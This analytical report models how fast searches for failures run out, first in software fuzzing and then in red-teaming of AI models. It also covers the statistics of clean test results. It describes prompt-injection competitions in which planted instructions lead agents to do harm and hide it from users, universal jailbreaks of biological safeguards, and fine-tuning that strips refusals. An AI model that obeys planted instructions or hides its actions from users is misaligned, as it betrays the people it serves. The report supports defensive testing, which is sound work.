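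A related formula estimates the number of unseen paths as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. Here the estimate is 144/12, or 12 paths. By Böhme's extrapolation formula, another 1,000 inputs should reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance that the next input finds a new path to about 0.4 per cent. A manager can compare the expected gain with the cost of the inputs before paying for them.

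The estimate can be badly wrong if inputs rarely pass the program's first checks. Many file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program rejects any file that lacks it. A fuzzer that never produces the sequence gets the same rejection thousands of times. No species has turned up exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new one is zero, although the fuzzer has tested almost none of the program.

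The formula also assumes that inputs are independent draws, but modern fuzzers build on their earlier finds, and a single find can let them reach a new region of code. When Böhme tested the estimates on AFL, using six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, the errors were reasonably small and shrank as the runs got longer. But later work by Böhme and others, which Shirai and colleagues summarise, found that existing methods substantially underestimated the remaining risk for fuzzers that build on their finds.

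Even a correct estimate covers only the failures that the fuzzer's checker can recognise. A program may let the wrong person read a file without crashing, and a checker for memory errors won't flag it. The estimate also applies only to the next input from this particular fuzzer. At 1,000 inputs a second, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per input happens about every 17 minutes.

### Why a flat curve may rise again

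Estimating the next discovery is much easier than estimating the total. Bobukh's argument against long forecasts, in the Microsoft post on fuzzing curves, can be put in a formula with two groups of bugs:

U(N) = a₀(1 − e^(−p₀N)) + a₁(1 − e^(−p₁N))

U(N) is the expected number of bugs found after N inputs. The two groups contain a₀ and a₁ bugs, and the chance that one input triggers a given bug is p₀ in the first group and p₁ in the second.

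Suppose 50 bugs each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being triggered by an input, and another 50 each have a 1-in-100-million chance. After 100,000 inputs, the fuzzer has found practically all of the first group and, on average, a twentieth of one bug from the second. If the tester continues to a million inputs, they will probably find nothing new. The curve will then have been flat for nine-tenths of the run, and any reasonable fit will give a total of about 50 bugs, even though another 50 remain. Good and Turing's estimate doesn't help much either, because it can correctly give a tiny chance of finding something new without showing how many bugs share that chance.

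Real curves sometimes turn upwards. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed libxml2, a library for reading structured text files, the amount of newly covered code rose faster than their law predicted. They kept fuzzing for three months and found two phases, each with its own straight line. Bobukh's Microsoft post also describes a 2008 presentation by Jason Shirk, Lars Opstad and Dave Weinstein, who ran one fuzzer for 27 million inputs without its curve flattening.

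### Different fuzzers

Bobukh suspected that the chance of finding a bug depends more on the fuzzer than on the product. A bug that one fuzzer hits once in a billion inputs may turn up once in a thousand with another that alters files differently. On the logarithmic curve, doubling a long run finds only about as many new bugs as the previous doubling did. A different fuzzer starts on the steep part of its own curve, so it can find more for the same money if it misses different bugs.

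Windows Vista had a bug of this kind in the code for animated mouse cursors. Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista* quotes Michael Howard of Microsoft as saying that the company had fuzzed the code extensively, as its rules required. But the files it started from each contained only one record of a certain type, and triggering the bug required two. More random changes of the same sort would have been unlikely to help. eWeek's *Lets Get Fuzzing* reported that another company, Beyond Security, quickly wrote a fuzzer for that file format and soon found the bug. Beyond Security already knew the bug existed, so its speed isn't a fair comparison.

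Google has had similar misses. OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, was already testing the video decoder dav1d when Galloway (2024), a Google engineer, found a memory flaw in it. The service also missed a severe flaw in the image library libwebp that attackers were exploiting, according to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*. These cases show that a very large amount of fuzzing can leave a serious bug in place. They can't be used to estimate how often a second fuzzer finds bugs the first missed, because people rarely write about one that found nothing.

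Each new fuzzer has to be set up, and people with the skill to do it are scarce. Shirai and colleagues cite a survey in which fuzzing experts named configuration and compilation among their main difficulties. Running an existing fuzzer for longer takes almost no skilled labour. A developer should therefore run each fuzzer for a while before adding another, but probably not until its curve is completely flat.

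### How much fuzzing people pay for

Google began fuzzing continuously on more than 25,000 machines in December 2016. Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 this had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. Böhme complained in 2018 that OSS-Fuzz gave every project roughly the same amount of time, although some stopped making progress after a few hours and others kept making progress for days. Moving time from the stalled projects to the others would have found more bugs in the same total time.

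Shirai and colleagues examined 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects. A session typically lasts about ten minutes, and most projects get one a day. Fuzzing found a bug in 36 per cent of projects in the first session and 20 per cent in the second. The share first fell below 5 per cent at session 26, then settled around a median of 2.19 per cent, declining slightly over thousands of sessions.

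Most of the long plateau probably comes from new bugs rather than old ones that had escaped hundreds of sessions. Under the logarithmic law, the discovery rate on a fixed program falls roughly as one over the time spent, so by the thousandth session it would be well below 0.1 per cent. But developers kept adding code to these programs, and an earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite traced 77 per cent of fuzzing bugs to recent changes. A developer who keeps changing a product needs a large search budget at the start and a smaller continuing one after that. Shirai and colleagues recommend putting extra effort into roughly the first 25 sessions and into the period after any large change.

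Researchers who compare fuzzers commonly run them for at least 24 hours, a convention based on evidence about how long differences between fuzzers take to appear. An industry report cited by Shirai and colleagues recommends at least a week and ideally 30 days. None of these durations depends on how much damage a missed bug would do, which was half of the stopping rule in the previous section.

Microsoft set minimum numbers of inputs instead. BizTech (2006) reported that its rules required at least 100,000 damaged files for every file format and parser (the part of a program that reads a given kind of file). A later version, in Microsoft's *Phase 4*, raised the minimum to 500,000 for programs on ordinary computers, including at least 250,000 since the last serious bug. For the Xbox and Windows CE, a system for small devices, it required 100,000 clean inputs since the last serious bug. Code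 that reads network traffic had to handle 100,000 malformed packets without an error.

Some evidence supports the higher figure. In the 2008 presentation, Shirk, Opstad and Weinstein reported fuzzing more than 250 Windows Vista parsers, and most of the parsers that crashed at all did so within 500,000 inputs. That makes it a sensible test of whether a parser has any easy bugs, but a much weaker test of whether any bugs remain. Even 250,000 inputs without a crash would be weak evidence, since a run of that length has a 78 per cent chance of missing a bug that one input in a million triggers.

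Restarting the count after each serious bug makes developers search longer where they are still finding them, which a flat total would not do. But the 500,000-input minimum is outdated, because a fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second reaches it in a little over eight minutes. A team can also meet the minimum with inputs that would hardly ever trigger the bug, as the animated cursor case showed.

Böhme met the makers of a fuzzer used in a security certification for medical devices, including machines on which lives depend. The certification specified neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable level of remaining risk. Individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

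### A new kind of searcher

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, is old and heavily studied. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The flaws had been in every version since 2012. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol.

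The security firm Quarkslab had already audited PHP's core. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) listed 27 issues, of which 17 affected security and three were of high severity. Because money was short, the audit covered only the most critical parts of the code. Two teams later found the same serious flaws within weeks of each other, which suggests that these flaws had become fairly easy to find for searchers with the new tools. Before then, a developer might reasonably have concluded from the audit and more than a decade of use that few serious flaws were left that searchers could realistically find.

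Mihail Kirov, who took part in the earlier Quarkslab audit, wrote in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he had already reported two problems in that part of PHP in 2024. The audit classed one of them as only a crash. In 2026, three teams working separately each found a way to attack servers through that defect, all within six weeks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reported that a small group of maintainers had known of the bug. So the new searchers contributed partly by discovering how much harm a known defect could do, which a count of distinct bugs would miss.

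The new kind of searcher was a person with an old idea, working with an AI that could follow it through a great deal of code. Calif said that it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Calif's *php2shell* starts with a related flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004.

In a simpler example, Searchlight Cyber had GPT-5.6 Sol look for a way into WordPress, the website software, using a prompt adapted from one OpenAI wrote for a mathematics problem. The model found a flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The company's researcher at first doubted the finding, because WordPress had had no significant flaw of that kind this decade. The model then built a full attack in just over ten hours for about $25, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*. That price excludes the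 researchers' time, and one success doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

In the stopping formula, a better searcher raises *b*, the daily chance of finding each hidden failure, and may also lower *c*, the cost of a day. Either change can make it worth resuming a search that the developer was right to stop earlier. The developer therefore needs to revisit the decision when search tools improve, even if the product hasn't changed. Attackers can buy many of the same tools, so the developer may not have long to resume the search.

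## How fast red teaming of AI models runs out of new failures

Nobody has measured a discovery curve for an AI model as carefully as Böhme and Falk measured fuzzing. Researchers have measured parts of one, such as how rare the rarest failures are and how often people and machines succeed in causing them. These measurements suggest that AI models, like ordinary software, have a long tail of failures that are hard to find. But the number of failures a search finds depends heavily on what the tester counts as one failure, which is a much smaller problem in fuzzing.

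### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester who tries each query once will probably see only refusals, but can learn how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer by measuring its elicitation probability.

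To make a forecast, the tester measures the elicitation probability p of each query in a small sample and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The tester takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, the points should fall roughly on a straight line. The tester fits a line to them and extends it to the rarer queries that a larger sample would contain.

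Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest among n queries. If the line is straight, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the failure once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 10,000. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, and it should fall by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in n.

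| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no failures, even though one user in a million might send a query that produces a failure one time in fifteen.

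Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

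The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were so tiny that even these errors were small in absolute terms.

These tests mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but the test required at least a million answers.

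The forecasts can also help a red-teamer choose between many cheap queries and a few expensive ones. In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote queries cheaply and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better ones at an assumed 10 to 100 times the price. If Sonnet costs ten times as much, a budget that buys 50,000 Haiku queries buys 5,000 from Sonnet. The red-teamer takes a small sample from each model, fits a line to each sample, extends the lines to 50,000 queries for Haiku and 5,000 for Sonnet, and buys from the model with the higher forecast. This method picked the better model in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that won more often. It was most useful when the choice mattered most, picking correctly 79 per cent of the time when the actual results differed by more than a factor of 100.

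*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to measure elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. The method adjusts a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then samples from the altered model. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely counts for a thousandth as much. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has and most outsiders don't.

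Angell and colleagues also measured how often small models give harmful answers when the same request is repeated, using 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, and to 74 per cent within 10,000 tries, an average gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tries. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Innocent rewording of a request could change its chance of success by several orders of magnitude, so results for one wording are a poor guide to the others.

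### Queries that the sample leaves out

The forecast works only if the small sample includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested it on real chatbot prompts labeled "toxic", forecasting the highest chance, for any single prompt, that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

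Fuzzing has the same problem when a program contains a second group of bugs that are much harder to trigger. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, in which case extrapolating from its results cannot reveal these failures. A million users sending one prompt each will send about 100 such prompts.

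Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, but on the toxic prompts the typical factor was only 3.3. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that users don't adapt their queries to the model's replies, so they are more useful for predicting accidents than misuse.

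### Deciding which tests to repeat

Testers can waste much of a budget on tests that the model always passes. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied 824 recorded trials of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, acting as an agent in 70 simulated airline customer-service scenarios. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios, so a tester who divided trials evenly would run about a third of them on those 24.

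Their alternative gives each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that nobody can reverse, and estimates how likely the scenario is to fail. Before every trial, it draws a random failure probability for each scenario from the range consistent with the evidence so far, multiplies it by the impact score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. This range is wide for a scenario with few trials, so the method sometimes draws a high value and runs that scenario again. High draws are rare after many clean trials. The method also uses features such as whether a payment is involved to guess which untried scenarios will fail.

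Adaptive allocation found 5.0 times as many impact-weighted failures per dollar as even allocation with a budget of 50 trials, but only 1.16 times as many with 700. These figures count only the cost of the simulated customer, which was less than ten cents for 50 trials.

Up to 300 trials, the adaptive method used about 2 per cent of its budget on scenarios that never failed. This share rose to 12 per cent at 500 trials and 23 per cent at 700, because the method had used up the recorded trials of the scenarios that could fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury treat the rise as the point after which further testing increases confidence that the remaining scenarios are safe but no longer discovers failures.

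The fivefold gain overstates the benefit to a developer who wants new failures to repair, because it counts a scenario that fails ten times as ten failures. Fifty evenly allocated trials covered 50 different scenarios, so the roughly 22 failures they found were all in different scenarios. The adaptive method found about 44 failures in 50 trials, but many must have been repeats, since the scenarios that could fail did so in only about two-thirds of their trials. Repeats help to measure how often a serious failure happens, but a developer who mainly wants new failures should drop a scenario once it has failed often enough to diagnose. That developer would then reach the turning point much sooner.

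### What people find

People can invent new attacks after a fixed set of scenarios runs out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to plant instructions in emails, web pages and files so that an AI agent reading them would do harm and hide it from its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded about once in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and about once in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per success, not counting the value of the participants' time.

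For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. This doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who found a working attack could reword it and score again. Fuzzing can produce the same straight line when one bug causes repeated crashes and the operator counts crashes instead of bugs.

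Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attempts by method into 27 strategies. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Of the five most widely applicable groups of attacks, four each came from a single participant. One additional skilled person may therefore add more to a search than thousands of further attempts by the same crowd.

Professional red teams publish less about how many failures they find. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes expert testing of an agent that could browse the web and run commands, but omits details of the prompt injections to avoid helping attackers. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards over three campaigns, about two and a half years of work for one person.

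The UK AI Security Institute attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025, while OpenAI fixed the flaws the Institute found. The work led to more than a dozen detailed reports and uncovered a set of universal jailbreaks, among other flaws. By the end, developing another universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many of the system's warnings. The search was clearly finding less for the same effort, at least partly because the safeguards had improved. Outsiders can't plot a discovery curve from this without the date of each report and the hours spent on it.

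Other testers kept finding failures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and could exploit them by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the agent. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media. Many jailbreaks are much milder than a universal attack on biological safeguards, so these claims don't show that the experts had missed what they were looking for.

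### A model trained to attack

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated red-teamers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. It has since trained a much stronger automated red-teamer, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting its attacks while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different attacks.

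OpenAI built its own copy of the competition arena and compared attacks on GPT-5.1 by GPT-Red and by human red-teamers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent. These figures depend on how many attempts each side made, which OpenAI didn't report. It didn't report costs either, so the comparison doesn't give a price per failure. If the human figure comes from the original competition, people also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most other models, because the organisers added it only for the second main wave. Even so, the gap is wide enough that GPT-Red is probably better at finding failures.

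Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product. A company that releases many models can spread this large fixed cost over all of them. Once the system is trained, each further attack needs only the computing to run it, so the company should search for longer than it would with human testers. OpenAI says it kept finding new threats as it scaled up this training, but it reported success rates, not the number of new kinds of failure found per extra unit of computing.

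OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, so GPT-Red has nearly run out of these attacks that work on this model. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to Penligent, a security company that summarised the model's system card.

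### When the model outgrows its testers

The yield of a search also depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. If A is the attacker's score and T the target's, both as fractions, their typical curve for the success rate S is

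logit(S) = 1.73 × [logit(A) − logit(T)] − 0.79

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The curve is S-shaped, and success falls quickly once the target is the more capable of the two. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 0.898, which gives these forecasts:

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for the human |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% |
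| 0.98 | 2% |

Successes become about 14 times rarer between the second row and the last, so the same person would need to do roughly 14 times as much work for each one.

No people took part in this experiment, and an exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking or resisting. Four early Llama models resisted far better than the curve predicts, perhaps because of heavy safety training. In the public competition, where the attackers were human, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and the difference could have been due to chance. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a model trained specifically to attack might beat the forecast. GPT-Red may be an example, since it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to GPT-5.5.

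The general tendency still matters for a budget, because a falling yield may mean that the testers have fallen behind the model and that a stronger attacker would still find many failures. A developer should therefore try the most capable attacker it has before it stops testing. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend retesting released systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

### Judging without a crash

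A crash is clear evidence that a fuzzer has found a failure, but identifying a language model's failures usually takes judgment. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that no fixed text-matching rule can tell whether a jailbreak has worked, so a person or another model has to judge the conversation. Some failures do leave a clear trace, such as a forbidden payment or a planted secret that appears in a reply. But in the public competition, a simple program could judge only 7 of the 41 scenarios by itself.

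Bad judging can waste most of the effort put into a search. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated search for failures in an agent produced 26 findings, but only five were real attacks. If a person needs an hour to check each finding, each real attack requires an average of more than five hours of checking, on top of the search.

The cost of reviewing false alarms per real failure grows as failures get rarer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If one answer in 1,000 is a real failure, about half the flags are correct. If only one in 100,000 is a real failure, reviewers have to dismiss about 100 false alarms for each one. The cost of finding each failure can therefore rise even faster than the discovery curve implies, and late in a search, improving the judge may be worth more than running more attacks.

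Developers can use a cheaper judge to guide an attack, as long as a reliable judge checks all the attempts afterwards. When Panfilov and colleagues varied the guiding judge in this setup, the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within 25 attempts hardly changed.

### Repairs and new models

A repair to a model can cover a whole family of failures, whereas a software patch often removes a single bug. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. For such a find, the developer should set D in the stopping formula to the harm from the whole family rather than the harm from one successful prompt.

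Later training can also undo a repair. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models using about 1,500 training examples. They did this on purpose, but it suggests that safety training can be fragile. A newer product can also be less robust than an earlier one. In tests of attacks that try to make an agent fetch and leak private data, ChatGPT Agent resisted 67 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent, although the newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions. A developer therefore needs to rerun old attacks after every substantial change.

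Rerunning old attacks is an easy way to start testing a new model, but it isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Testers therefore have to repeat part of the search with each release to find attacks suited to the new model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has become a regular event for much the same reason, with four rounds between April and August 2026.

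### Which curve the data support

The evidence fits a long tail better than Goel and Okumoto's exponential curve, which assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. The straight line that Jones and colleagues fitted implies a long tail. A tester who samples N answers to every query will mostly break the queries whose elicitation probability is above 1/N. If the line holds, the share of queries broken is proportional to

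(ln N)^α

where α depends on the slope of the line. If α is 1, every tenfold increase in sampling breaks the same number of new queries, as on the logarithmic curve for fuzzing. In the worked example above, α is nearly 6, so each tenfold increase breaks more new queries than the one before, until most of them have been broken. On either curve, a developer who decides that failures are ten times as harmful should spend at least about ten times as much on search. Jones and colleagues didn't test their line in this way, and it describes only the queries most likely to succeed, so this is a reason to doubt the exponential curve more than a measurement of α.

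A search can also look finished when only one method has stopped finding new failures, as happens in fuzzing. ChatGPT Agent scored perfectly in six of the eight categories of OpenAI's standard test of forbidden requests, and OpenAI said the test no longer gave a useful signal. On a harder test that resembled real conversations, the scores ranged from 80 to 99 per cent.

A developer most needs a curve that plots the number of distinct, repairable kinds of failure found against hours or dollars spent, for a single model that doesn't change during the search. No such curve seems to be public. The competition produced either 8,648 failures or 27, depending on how they are grouped. For the expert campaigns and GPT-Red, either the costs or the number of failures is missing.

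A developer can get some idea of how fast new failures are running out by sorting the successful attacks in its records into families and applying the Good-Turing estimate used in the study of fuzzing. If 40 successful attacks fall into 12 families, three of which contain only one attack, the chance that the next success belongs to a new family is about 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. The estimate assumes that testers don't keep reusing an attack that works, so the developer should count each tester's rewordings of the same attack only once.

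## What finding nothing proves

Late in a search, the developer spends most of its money on days when testers find nothing. On day 50 of the worked example, the last day worth its cost, testers find an average of 0.4 failures, so about two days in three turn up nothing. The developer may rely on these results when it decides to release the model, so it needs to know how strong they are as evidence. They are good evidence that common failures are absent but very weak evidence about rare ones. Before testing starts, the developer can calculate roughly how common a failure must be for finding nothing to be good evidence against it.

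### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of requests. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below

3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works for more than about 30 trials.

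After 500 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 per cent. After 100,000, it is 3 in 100,000. But if people use the model a billion times, 500 clean trials are compatible with as many as 6 million failures, and 100,000 clean trials with as many as 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean trials.

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates how long testers would have to wait to see highly reliable aircraft software fail. If the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. An AI developer can run copies far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can, but a person or a program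 still has to judge every answer.

The 3/n bound is a ceiling on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8 per cent, which is 12 times the old rate. The paper instead starts from what doctors knew about the old dye and estimates the risk to the next patient at 0.022 per cent. A developer that treats 3/n as the expected failure rate will likewise tend to overstate the remaining harm and search for too long. It can do better by starting from the record of a similar earlier model, though the new model may have failures that the old one lacked.

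Using the rule of three's ceiling can also lead to too little caution. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 per cent if the ceiling was used as the rate of false alarms, but 5.3 per cent with a realistic estimate of that rate. A developer that assumes the worst about false alarms from its automated judge would likewise dismiss too many real failures.

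### How far a clean result moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change a developer's mind. Suppose that the failure rate is either p, which would be too high, or half of p, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its chance under the high rate divided by its chance under the low one:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

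The developer multiplies its odds that the rate is high by Λ. If Λ is close to 1, the clean result has taught it almost nothing. To cut the odds by a factor of F, it needs about

n ≈ 2 ln(F)/p

clean trials. If the high rate is 1 in 100, 458 clean prompts cut the odds tenfold, so a developer that thought the two rates equally likely now gives the high one a 9 per cent chance. If the high rate is 1 in 1,000, 520 clean prompts give a Λ of 0.77, and the same developer moves only from 50 per cent to about 44. Kaur's figures for other cases are:

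| High failure rate | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the developer needs to cut the odds that the model is unsafe depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the developer needs to cut them a hundredfold. A developer that starts out 90 per cent confident that the model is safe needs about half as many trials.

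Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. On that assumption, a clean result can't halve the odds of the high rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A failure at that rate would happen about 14,000 times in a billion uses. A clean result can cut the odds tenfold only if the high rate is at least about 4.6 in 100,000.

The 458 clean prompts favour an "acceptable" failure rate of 1 in 200 over a rate of 1 in 100, but most people wouldn't call a model safe if it gave dangerous help once in 200 requests. Comparing the 1 in 100 rate with a model that never fails would be more natural, but it only halves the number of trials needed, so the boundary barely moves.

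The limit of 100,000 trials is not firm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations with a single model. With that many independent trials and a judge that missed nothing, the boundary for halving the odds would be about 2 in a million. A richer developer can lower the boundary by paying for more trials, but cutting it in half takes twice as many.

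Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run that has one failure. When the high rate is 1 in 100, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, but weaker. When the high rate is 1 in 10,000, a single failure is instead evidence for the high rate, and it is about 26 times as strong as the evidence from a clean run. A failure that testers can reproduce also settles whether the model can fail in that way, which no number of clean trials can do.

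### What public test sets can show

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test sets, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the sets are at least that large. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, reaching the same threshold takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the sets contains. A model with that rate has a 59 per cent chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts, over 140 times as many as the largest set contains.

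Comparing two models is harder still. A developer that has halved its failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With the eight sets, its chance would be between 15 and 59 per cent, depending on the set.

The audit uses only the size of each test set and assumes the failure rates. It also mixes different kinds of test, including XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions. It therefore shows the most that sets of these sizes could prove, but doesn't assess how well the prompts were chosen.

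### A better search instead of more prompts

For rare failures, a developer can get more evidence from a search that separates safe models from unsafe ones than from a longer list of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of n clean campaigns as

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

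Suppose a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio (Λ) of 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

A high attack success rate isn't enough, because it measures only q₁. Suppose another team also breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models but breaks 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge counts harmless answers as successes. A clean campaign by this team cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third, and five in a row cut them less than one by the better team. If it broke 90 per cent of both, its clean results wouldn't change the odds at all. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are scarce. To measure them, a developer has to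 run the team against one model known to have the failure and another that lacks it.
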